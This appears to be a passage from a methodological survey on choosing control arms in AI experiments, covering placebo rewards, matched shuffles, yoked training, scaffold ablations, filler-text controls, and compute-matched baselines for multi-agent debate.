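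Random feedback can also affect accuracy when it is given in a prompt. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers repeatedly and sees a message about its reward after each try. On Qwen2.5-7B, false messages gave lower accuracy than real ones but higher accuracy than the ordinary baseline. When a model keeps failing a hard question, a supposedly false message that calls its answer wrong is correct. The paper's explanation for the gain over the baseline is that any message calling the answer wrong helps in these cases, because the model then reconsiders.

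### When a small random reward does harm

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran 74 training arms on language-model agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks. One treatment gave the agent a small extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. As a placebo, Wang replaced this reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. The placebo agent succeeded 23.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the untouched baseline.

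The damage comes from a step in GRPO that divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and noise gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the noise were ten times smaller, these four weights would be identical. A group with one real success, worth 10 points, and three failures gives +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The algorithm therefore treats meaningless differences among failures as about as important as the difference between failure and success. (Wang's software calculates the average over single steps of the game, which allows even larger weights.)

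The agent trained with the real prediction reward did worse than the one trained with noise. It learned to stay in situations that it could predict perfectly, and its success rate fell to 1.0%. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the agent scored 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it.

These results are why İşcan's rule needs its first gate. A treatment with no effect would beat the noise placebo by 26 points. Only a comparison with the untouched baseline shows that the placebo itself did harm, as being put on a waiting list may do in psychotherapy trials.

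Shao and colleagues ran an exact null control for GRPO by giving every answer a reward of zero. Each reward then equals the average, so every update is zero, and their model did not change. This arm can check the software, but because it is equivalent to the untrained model, it does not control for any side effects of training.

### A ladder of placebos

Wang also tried the prediction signal without a reward. In this version, the agent trained normally and additionally learned to reproduce the text of the next observation, by the ordinary next-token training that models get in pretraining. The success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 49.5% to 69.3%. It would be natural to conclude that an agent acts better once it has learned how its world works. To test that, Wang added the parts of the treatment one at a time:

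| What the agent additionally trained on | Success rate | Step | What the step isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 49.5% | | |
| The same data again | 48.9% | −0.6 | More updates |
| Random words | 61.5% | +12.6 | New text to learn, whatever it contains |
| Random words in the prediction format | 73.4% | +11.9 | The format |
| Real observations from the wrong steps | 76.0% | +2.6 | Text from the game |
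| Real observations from the right steps | 69.3% | −6.7 | Correct predictions |

The treatment scores 19.8 points above the untouched baseline but 6.7 below the best placebo. Wang concludes that learning arbitrary text acts as a regularizer, which keeps training from settling on poor solutions. Random changes to the weights are not enough to produce the gain. An arm that kept the structure of the extra training but randomly flipped the direction of its updates scored 43.2%, within the range of the baseline.

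Chance in the evaluation and variation between training runs weaken the evidence for the separate steps. The evaluation gives each score a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of about 4.8. The last two steps are within or close to that noise. The two steps of about 12 points are well outside it, but they involve arms with only one training run, and repeated runs differed a lot. Three runs with correct predictions scored 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0%.

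The averages over three runs are a better guide, at 60.9% for correct predictions, 61.8% for observations from the wrong steps, 70.6% for random words in the right format and 46.7% for the baseline. They support the claim that correct content was unnecessary, but not any ranking of the placebos. All the arms trained for only a quarter of the usual budget, and Wang reports 67.2% for a check at full budget. Part of the placebos' advantage may therefore be faster learning, which a longer baseline run could match.

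Wang stresses that the sizes of the effects also change between setups. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the same extra training gained 11.0 points with one seed and lost 9.9 with another. On an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct predictions fell to zero success and stayed there, while the third reached 72.4%. The shuffled version reached 78.6% and did not collapse. Correct content may therefore have been a risk at that size, with no clear benefit. But this could be luck, because if every such run had a two-thirds chance of collapse, the two comparison arms of this kind would still both avoid it about 11% of the time.

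### Shuffles that keep the difficulty

A careless shuffle changes more than the pairing of inputs with labels. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) needed an unusually careful shuffle in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* because their claim is hard to believe. They report that a model can get better at programming by learning which everyday words another model prefers.

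One experiment used two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first copy, the teacher, was trained on code. It was then given short prompts that asked for a choice between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket". The prompts were selected because the original model was almost undecided on them, so even a slight change in the weights could tip the choice. The second copy, the student, was trained only on the teacher's 5,664 choices, which contained no code. It scored 51.22% on HumanEval+, a programming test.

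A sceptic would say that any training on short answers might have this effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained further students on the same prompts with different choices:

| Choices in the control arm | Control score | Student's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's own | 46.65% | 4.57 (0.91 to 8.54) |
| The teacher's, shuffled | 46.19% | 5.03 (0.91 to 9.30) |
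| The teacher's, with the exact matching described below | 45.88% | 5.34 (1.22 to 9.60) |

The simple shuffle preserves how often the teacher picked the first or second option. But the options differ from prompt to prompt, so the shuffled answers can contain different words. They can also contradict the original model more often, or on prompts where it had a stronger preference. Training on an answer the model considered unlikely changes the weights more than training on a likely one, so the shuffled arm's weights may change more than the real arm's.

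The matched version prevents both. It uses the same words the same number of times, groups the prompts by difficulty, and keeps the number of disagreements with the original model equal within each group. Only the pairing of words with prompts differs. In this case the simpler controls gave nearly the same result, but researchers could only learn that by running the stricter one.

The interval from 1.22 to 9.60 is wide, but a larger replication makes the result more convincing. Zhang and colleagues built five new sets of prompts, trained a new teacher for each, and ran three seeds per set. The student beat its matched control in all 15 pairs, by 4.80 points on average. The students started from the same model as the teacher, so the result does not show that word choices can transfer programming skill to unrelated models.

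### Yoked twins

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns more rewards as it improves, but a coin toss with a fixed probability gives rewards at the same average rate throughout training. A yoked twin removes this difference by receiving exactly the rewards that another copy of the model earned, in the same order.

The design comes from research on learned helplessness in the 1960s, in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the dogs without control later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. The psychologist Russell Church objected that individual dogs differ. Each shock ended at a moment that suited the dog with the working panel, and testing more pairs would not remove this bias.

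*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) compared pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a text game where each copy answered A or B on each of two turns. In each pair, one copy was usually rewarded for answering B and then A, and the other received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz measured how quickly both copies learned a new version of the game. The copies whose answers had affected their rewards gained 4.02 points more than the others (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16) and did better in all eight pairs.

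Comparing a copy only with its yoked twin doesn't show whether having control over rewards helped the first or lacking it hurt the second. Schulz therefore added copies that received no rewards but did the same supervised practice on a second game as the others. These copies learned about as fast as the yoked twins, so most of the difference came from the benefit of having control, and the yoked training had almost no effect on later learning in this case.

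The yoked training changed the copies in other ways. Answering B on the first turn carried a small penalty, the only thing the yoked copies could influence. They learned to avoid it and answered A twice in 2,369 of 4,096 games, compared with 23 for the copies with control. Each yoked copy had therefore received the same rewards as its counterpart but practised different answers, and practice alone could have made one of them learn faster. When Schulz replayed the answers of the copies with control to copies that got no reward, those copies showed much of the advantage too.

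A second experiment removed this difference by using answers written in advance. Both twins trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards depended on the answers. In a comparison of 16 pairs, that twin again learned a new task faster. This experiment is better evidence about the cause than the first, but it is further from practice, because models in ordinary reinforcement learning learn from their own attempts and neither twin did.

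## What an agent keeps when its scaffold is removed

An agent without its scaffold still needs some way to receive the task and return an answer, so "no scaffold" can refer to at least three arrangements.

The barest control is a single call, in which the model reads the task once and its response counts as the answer. The second is a bare loop, which also lets the model run commands, read their output and try again before submitting an answer. The third is a vendor's default agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, without the add-on the researchers want to measure. These products come with long system prompts and many tools, so a control arm built on one of them can contain more scaffold than another team's treatment arm.

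### One scaffold and five controls

The agent in *The Little Scientist* writes a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA, then tries to improve it. The full scaffold makes the language model, GLM-4.7, follow the scientific method. The agent states a hypothesis, predicts the next score, changes the program, tests it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. It also keeps notes on what seems to work.

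The "no scaffold" arm keeps the loop but drops all of these steps. The floor prompt is even shorter and contains only the problem statement, the testing instructions, a starting program and the agent's last attempt.

In the one-shot arm, an agent with no history submits one program. Each run used about a million tokens, so "one-shot" means one submission rather than one model call. An agent in the loop gets 15 tested submissions and keeps the best, so the study also estimates the best result from 15 separate one-shot agents. The one-shot agents in the table had the full scaffold's prompt.

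The full scaffold scored 0.794 on 15 synthetic test cases, averaged over ten runs. Its measured value depends on the control:

| Control arm | Control score | Full scaffold minus control |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot agent, average | 0.764 | +0.030 |
| Loop without scaffold, overall score as the only feedback | 0.811 | −0.017 |
| Loop without scaffold | 0.846 | −0.052 |
| Best of 15 one-shot agents | 0.846 | −0.052 |
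| Loop with the floor prompt | 0.890 | −0.095 |

A team that compared the full scaffold only with the average one-shot agent would report a gain, even though the scaffolded agent had 15 tries and the one-shot agent had one. If the team used the floor prompt as its control instead, it would report a loss three times as large.

The second row is there because detailed feedback on each test case could count as part of the scaffold or part of the task. The paper is inconsistent about whether the "no scaffold" agents received this feedback. Its list of runs describes them as receiving only an overall score, but elsewhere it compares the "no scaffold" arm with a separate score-only arm. That comparison makes sense only if the "no scaffold" agents did get detailed feedback.

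The arms also differ in both the prompt and the loop. With the full scaffold's prompt, working in a loop scored 0.052 lower than drawing 15 fresh attempts. With the "no scaffold" prompt, the two scored the same. The study ran no one-shot agents with the floor prompt, so it can't directly show whether the 0.890 came from the shorter prompt or from the loop. Its author attributes the score to the loop, and there is some indirect support for this. Agents with the floor prompt and agents with the full scaffold started from similar scores, roughly 0.77 and 0.76, but the first group improved by 0.116 and the second by 0.035.

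With ten runs per arm, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.063 between two arms. The gap between the full scaffold and the floor prompt is larger than that, but most of the other gaps are not. The author registered the prediction that no ablation would beat the full scaffold and added the floor-prompt arm later, so the reversal is exploratory. It also comes from a single-author preprint on one model and one task.

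The floor prompt's advantage disappeared on real DNA data. On 53 held-out datasets, the best program from any full-scaffold agent scored 0.877, compared with 0.876 for the best one-shot program and 0.874 for the best floor-prompt program. The best of many programs is a poor guide to average performance, but some agents in the loop were probably fitting the 15 test cases. In one "no scaffold" run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the synthetic score kept rising. A long loop gives an agent more chances to overfit, so the ranking of the control arms can depend on the test as well as the scaffold.

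### Three scaffolds on the same questions

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on 139 of its questions, with hypotheses registered in advance:

- ReAct, a bare loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model plays three roles. The first divides up the task, the second does the work and the third reviews it.
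- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold. A model's scaffold gap is its accuracy with the best scaffold minus its accuracy with the worst, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, all runs | Harder questions, faulty runs excluded |
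|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs all used Anthropic's models. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software could not read, and this mostly stopped runs with the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers makes the planning scaffolds look worse than they are. Excluding them may make the scaffolds look better than they are, because the fault occurred when an agent fetched web pages, and questions that need more pages may be harder.

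With the faulty runs excluded, Opus scored 84% on the harder questions with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct, which is the paper's headline gap of 28 points. Counting every run reduces the gap to 14 points, and the true figure plausibly lies between the two.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, which the table lists from least to most capable, this was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, possibly because Opus can answer most easy questions in any loop, so a better scaffold adds little.

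The effect also varied between developers. On the harder questions, with every run counted, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct by 11.2 points for Haiku (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 20.2) and 14.0 for Opus (6.2 to 22.1). The differences were 5.8 points for Gemini and 1.6 for GPT-5.5, neither distinguishable from zero. More structure can also lower accuracy. Haiku's fell to 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, the worst of its three scaffolds.

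The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence of any effect. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. GPT-5.5's confidence interval on the harder questions narrowly excludes zero, but that is weaker evidence than it would be for a difference between two scaffolds chosen in advance.

More seriously, ReAct had different tools. It kept the web browser from the software's standard version, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and tools. Starace acknowledges this and recommends comparing the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, so a scaffold's structure alone may change that model's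 score by about 11 points.

### The vendor's agent as the control

An agent can use an outside service such as GitHub, which stores code, in two common ways: by typing commands into a command line or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard for giving a model descriptions of the operations a service offers. These descriptions take up space in the prompt, and published estimates of MCP's token use range from about 3 to 35 times that of the command line.

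Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tried to measure that cost. They gave seven agent scaffolds the same six-step job on GitHub, such as applying a supplied patch and requesting its inclusion in the project. Then they checked the stored code to see whether the agent had done the work. Two of the scaffolds, pi and Tau, have no MCP support. The other five ran both with an MCP server and without one, and the team counted the tokens that each agent sent to its model:

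| Scaffold | Median input tokens, command line only | With MCP, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 16.09 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 0.84 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 0.95 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 0.57 |

Any figure in the middle column could serve as the "no MCP" control in a study, yet the largest is 28 times the smallest. Without an MCP server, Claude Code still sends descriptions of its 27 built-in tools with every request. Its prompt contains about 22,000 tokens before any of the task is added, more than pi used for the entire job.

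The factor of 28 is uncertain because the medians cover different mixes of models and Claude Code's comes from only two completed runs. A comparison within one model is cleaner. When a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had only the command line, its completed runs used between 17,416 tokens (with Tau) and 306,490 (with qwen-code), a factor of about 18. Repeated runs of the same configuration typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and by 5.4 at most, so chance is unlikely to explain the range.

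The effect of MCP is much less clear. In 13 pairs of runs with the same scaffold and model, the run with MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the run without it, with a median of 0.93. Alier Forment and colleagues call this inconclusive. Three of 19 runs failed in each arm, so removing MCP did not make the agents less reliable. The shell commands in the control arm can do everything the task requires, so this is another case where a substitute replaces the removed part. The result might not hold for a service without a good command-line program.

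Agents also may not use the treatment they receive. In an earlier experiment, the team attached an MCP server in 21 runs, but only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and another six used only the shell. A shell-only agent has the MCP descriptions in its prompt but works in the same way as the control agent, so the comparison no longer measures the cost of using MCP. Telling the agents which tools to use made little difference.

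Withholding the login details for the other route worked better. In the main experiment, all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls stayed on the command line, but two of the 17 recorded MCP runs never called an MCP tool. Researchers who want to know what an ablation removed should therefore record which tools the agents in each arm used, as well as which ones they had.

### Filler text for skills

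Many scaffold parts work by adding text to the prompt. Notes from earlier tasks and files of instructions give the model information, but they also make the prompt longer, which can distract the model or change the style of its answer. To separate these effects, researchers can use a placebo control for context, in which they replace the text with filler that has a similar form but is about something else.

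A skill is a file of instructions for one type of task, which software adds to the prompt when such a task comes up. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, had a language model write four skills, for cleaning data, querying databases, statistical analysis and reporting. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, each in a single call. In the control without a skill, the prompt contained only the task, which is about as close to a bare model as a test can get.

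Huang used instructions for setting up office supplies as filler, with the same layout as the real skill and a length within 1% of it. Huang calls this text "a control, not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. The pass rates were 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the filler.

The split used for placebo training, T − N = (T − P) + (P − N), applies here too, with T for the real text, P for the filler and N for no added text:

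−0.8 = 0.6 − 1.4

The real skill scored 0.6 points higher than the filler (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 3.4) but 0.8 points lower than no skill (−3.8 to 2.0). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the sign of the estimate depends on the control. A study that used only the filler as its control would have reported a small benefit, even though these estimates slightly favor leaving the skill out.

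The filler also helps check explanations. The real skills did worst at cleaning data, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% without a skill to 50.8% with one. Huang suggests this happened because general advice in the skill contradicted the task. In one case, the task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's advice was to copy the previous value, and the model followed the skill.

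The filler, advice about office supplies, can't contradict a data-cleaning task in that way, yet the pass rate with it was only 52.4%. Out of 126 results, there were eight fewer passes with the real skill and six fewer with the filler. Conflicting advice may explain some failures, but with numbers this small it is not clear that it caused more of them than any other text of the same length would have.

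The study might also have missed a modest benefit because models nearly always passed or nearly always failed most of the tasks. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had a pass rate between 30% and 80% without a skill. Huang did not test an expert-written skill, which could have shown whether even a good skill would raise pass rates on these tasks. Most of the models were well behind those available in 2026, and none could run code and correct its mistakes, as an agent in a loop can.

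### Irrelevant memories for coding agents

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory with agents that do work in a loop. It contains 111 programming tasks and records of earlier work on the same projects. The researchers gave the agent a short note on a similar past problem and how to fix it, or one fixed passage of everyday sentences with nothing about software, or no memory. Each agent tried every task four times in each condition. Three models ran all the conditions, with these results:

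| Model | No memory | Real memory | Irrelevant memory | Real minus none | Real minus irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| glm-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The irrelevant passage lowered the scores by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points. All three confidence intervals include zero, as do those for the gains from real memory over no memory. If the differences are real, the passage acted as a harmful placebo and made real memory look more useful than it was. On average, scores with real memory were 2.3 points higher than with no memory and 3.9 points higher than with the irrelevant passage. For deepseek-v4-pro, the entire 3.4-point advantage of real memory over the irrelevant passage came from the passage lowering the score.

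Even the 2.3 points may overstate the benefit of memory. The researchers kept a task only if one of the notes had helped another model, deepseek-v4-flash, solve it, so memory is unusually likely to help on these tasks.

The choice of control matters more for memory systems that must find a useful record by themselves. *VibeMemBench* also tested four existing systems with the same three models. Only one of the 12 combinations scored higher than the agent with no memory, but four scored higher than the agent given the irrelevant passage. One of the four, SimpleMem with deepseek-v4-pro, scored 66.9%, which is 3.2 points better than the irrelevant passage but 0.2 points worse than no memory. If its developers had used the irrelevant passage as their control, they could have reported a gain even though the system had not helped.

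### What the filler comparison measures

Comparing a real memory with filler text is a reasonable way to test whether the model uses the information in the memory. If any added text makes a model less accurate, the filler control separates that effect from the value of the information. But a developer who adds a memory also gets any loss of accuracy from the extra text, so T − N, the comparison with an empty prompt, is the relevant difference for deciding whether to add it.

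The defence also assumes that the filler and the real text do the same harm. There is some evidence that both do harm by adding length. In 62 cases where a memory system had lowered an agent's success and its record contained stray instructions, *VibeMemBench* deleted the lines with those instructions. This recovered an average of 0.60 successes out of four attempts. Deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48, which suggests that the amount of text was a larger problem than the instructions in it. Some of the recovery may be luck, because *VibeMemBench* picked cases that had gone badly, and such cases tend to go better when repeated.

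But filler can also do harm. A model may try to follow irrelevant instructions or to connect an unrelated passage to the task. In that case T − P overstates even the value of the information. Testing several kinds of filler would help to detect this, because if only length lowered performance, they should all lower it by about the same amount. Huang used a single topic and *VibeMemBench* a single passage. A fixed passage also can't match the length of every note it replaces, which may make its effect differ from theirs.

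If filler helps, the bias reverses and T − P understates the value of real content. This would happen in Wang's training runs, where random words raised an agent's success rate. An arm with no added text shows either problem, and the first gate in İşcan's rule serves the same purpose.

The no-text arm is not enough by itself, either, to show that an agent saved steps by reusing an earlier fix, because irrelevant text can also reduce the number of steps. In *VibeMemBench*, real memory shortened the work for all three models that also had an irrelevant-memory arm. With glm-5, the average number of steps per attempt fell from 77.1 with no text to 66.2 with real memory, but it also fell to 69.3 with an irrelevant passage. With deepseek-v4-pro, the irrelevant passage saved slightly more steps than the real memory did. Only kimi-k2.7-code worked faster with the real memory and at its usual pace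 with the irrelevant passage.

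## Controls given the same computation

A scaffold that calls the model many times gives it more chances to answer, which can raise its score even if the scaffold's design adds nothing. In *The Little Scientist*, for example, the full scaffold beat the average one-shot agent but not the best of 15.

The problem of unequal computation is largest for multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model read and respond to each other's output. These systems can easily make ten or more model calls where a single agent makes one. Kapoor and colleagues called for cost-controlled comparisons of agents in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), and several papers from 2026 try to work out what a fair comparison would require.

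The weakest commonly used control is greedy decoding, in which the model gives one answer and always picks the most likely next token. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. Best-of-n samples n answers and uses a test program, a scoring formula or another model to choose one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 60% and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. Best-of-five with a perfect checker still succeeds 92% of the time at that 40% rate, because it needs only one correct sample. All of these changes can occur without any interaction between the samples.

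### Separating coordination from computation

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a method for separating the two. The method records six resources for each system: thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools such as test programs.

Write M for the multi-agent system's score, G for the greedy score, and F for the highest score that any system without communication could reach on the multi-agent system's budget. "Without communication" means that no call reads the output of another line of reasoning and that a fixed rule, such as a vote, combines the answers. One agent that thinks for longer qualifies, and so does a vote over many samples. Then:

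M − G = [M − F] + [F − G]

The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is the compute effect. The same method separated the memory module's gain from that of the notes file. Nobody knows F, because nobody can try every way of using the compute budget, but researchers can measure the score V of one system that uses this budget, usually a majority vote. Since F is at least as high as V, M − V is an upper limit on the coordination effect.

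Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main example comes from *Debate or Vote* (2025) by Choi, Zhu and Li. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single run scored 0.670. Five agents that debated for two rounds scored 0.715, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over five samples scored 0.747. Sampling therefore added about 7.6 points, and the coordination effect was at most −3.1 points.

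The control was a vote over the debaters' five first-round answers, given before they had read anything by the others, so it used only part of the debate's computation. On average, this vote worked better than letting the agents discuss their answers.

### More or less than the team

Two systems rarely use exactly the same resources, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that they don't need to. If a control uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, it refutes the claim that coordination helped, because the team's resources would have been enough to run the control. To support the claim, a control has to use at least as much as the team and still score lower. Even that shows only a gain over that control, since there may be a better way to use the same resources.

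A control that uses less and scores lower settles nothing. This is the usual situation when a team beats a greedy answer.

To support a gain, researchers need to know how many samples cost as much as the team. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on, each agent reads the question again along with the other agents' latest answers. Let r be the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The number of single samples that use the same number of tokens is:

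k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the messages agents read from one another, which increase in number roughly with the square of the number of agents.

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, and the question and each answer are 500 tokens long. In the first round, each agent reads 500 tokens and writes 500, for a total of 5,000. In the second, each reads the question and the other four agents' answers, which is 2,500 tokens, and writes another 500, adding 15,000 in total. The debate therefore uses 20,000 tokens, as many as 20 single samples. A vote over five samples would match the number of agents but use only a quarter of the tokens. A third round would raise the debate's total to 35,000 tokens, or 35 samples.

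The 20 depends on the protocol. If agents also reread their own earlier answers, the debate costs as much as 22.5 samples.

### Nine studies with a different control

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 356 of them, a control that used no more resources matched or beat the team. In 51, the team beat a control that had at least as much of the resource that the study matched. The other 109 were undetermined.

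Five of the studies compared the same teams with both a greedy answer and a sampled control, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled control. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy answer were clearly larger than chance would produce, so the sampled control mostly removed weak leads. In the other 70 pairs, the team also beat the sampled control, but the control may have used far fewer tokens than the team, so many of those gains remain unproven.

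Replacing the greedy answer with a sampled control lowered the teams' measured advantage by 3.6 points on average, with the five studies weighted equally. This change measures only how much sampling helps a single model, because the team's score (M) cancels when its lead over the greedy answer (G) is subtracted from its lead over the sampled control (V): (M − V) − (M − G) = G − V. The more relevant result is that teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than the sampled or matched controls.

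*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) accounts for about half of the total deficit, because it provides 140 of the 474 comparisons and its teams scored 7.3 points below their controls. Without it, the average deficit falls to 2.9 points. Six of the nine studies also set out to audit claims about multi-agent systems and were sceptical of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore doesn't treat the average as an estimate for the whole literature. Under the model fitted to these studies, a new study could plausibly find an effect in either direction.

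### Debate and voting at measured cost

The same preprint includes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Mixture of agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |
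| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |

In the mixture of agents, five agents answer, five more calls each take all the answers as input and produce a new one, and a final call merges the new answers.

Debate scored 16 points higher than the greedy answer, which is the gain a team would report if it tested no other baseline. The vote scored 1.5 points higher than debate with 29% fewer tokens. The 95% confidence interval for debate's score minus the vote's is −6.5 to 3.5 points, so debate could still have a small advantage, but most of the 16 points can't be due to coordination.

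Extra attempts don't account for all of those points. The greedy runs often hit the limit on output length, and 16% of them contained no answer that the grading program could read, compared with 7% of the samples and 4% of the debate's calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted these outputs as wrong. A longer limit might have raised the greedy score, as a better extractor does.

The placebo control in the third row keeps the debate's rounds but replaces every message from another agent with an answer to a different question. It scored only 1.7 points below the real debate, so the content of the agents' messages seems to have mattered little here.

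Debate also made unanimity a less reliable sign of a correct answer. After three rounds, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Stopping after the first round and counting the votes would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and changed accuracy by an estimated −0.8 points (−5.1 to 3.4).

### Equal thinking tokens

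The experiment with Llama is weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering, because the Llama model has no such mode. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs under a limit on total thinking tokens. It tested Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, question sets that require a chain of several facts.

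The table shows the average accuracy, over all models and both tests, for the single agent and three of the designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question and each worker passes its result to the next. In the ensemble, workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer, which makes it a form of best-of-n.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
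|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads at every limit except 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate and the ensemble almost disappears at the highest limits. One reason is that the systems have the same limit but use different amounts of it. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single Qwen3 agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens on FRAMES and scored 26.3%. The ensemble used 5,571 and scored the same, and debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%.

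These two results count against a gain from coordination under the directional rule. A fourth design, in which agents with different roles worked in parallel, scored 27.1% with 4,850 tokens. The single agent used only about a quarter as many tokens, so the fourth design's lead could come from coordination or from the extra computation. A majority vote over three or four runs of the single agent would have been a better control, but the study didn't include one.

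MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages. Debate beat the ordinary single agent there at every token limit, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A single agent prompted to consider several interpretations of the question before answering scored 45.5%, so prompting accounted for part of the gap.

Part of the comparison with Gemini is also unreliable because Google's documentation describes the API's thinking budget as a guide, and the model can exceed it. On MuSiQue with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, the sequential design used 320 by Gemini 2.5 Pro's count, while the single agent used 84. The sequential design scored 39.3% and the single agent 30.8%, but their budgets were hardly equal.

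The thinking-token count may itself be wrong. With a limit of 10,000, the count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost the same for the sequential design (1,681) as for the single agent (1,687), but the visible reasoning had 684 words in one case and 251 in the other. The visible text may not contain all of the model's reasoning, so researchers can't tell whether the token counts or the word counts better reflect the computation used.

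Researchers also disagree about what counts as a multi-agent system. Tran and Kiela treat the sequential design as their main example of one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers it a single line of reasoning, because each step only continues from the previous ones. Leaving the sequential design out of the nine-study audit changes the average difference for Tran and Kiela's study from −0.7 points to +0.2.

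### Equal attempts or equal calls

Researchers comparing agents that act in an environment can equalize either attempts at the task or calls to the model. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried both in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. Their multi-agent system had a planner, an executor that takes the actions, and a critic, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model. A search program rewrote the prompts and kept the versions that worked best.

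With equal attempts, the team gets two to three times as many model calls as the single agent. With equal calls, the team's search can try fewer prompts, because each of its attempts uses more calls. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the single agent and the team both scored 73.9% with equal attempts. With equal calls, the single agent scored 75.4% and the team 76.9%. Searching for a better prompt raised the single agent's score by 9.7 points, much more than using a team did under either condition.

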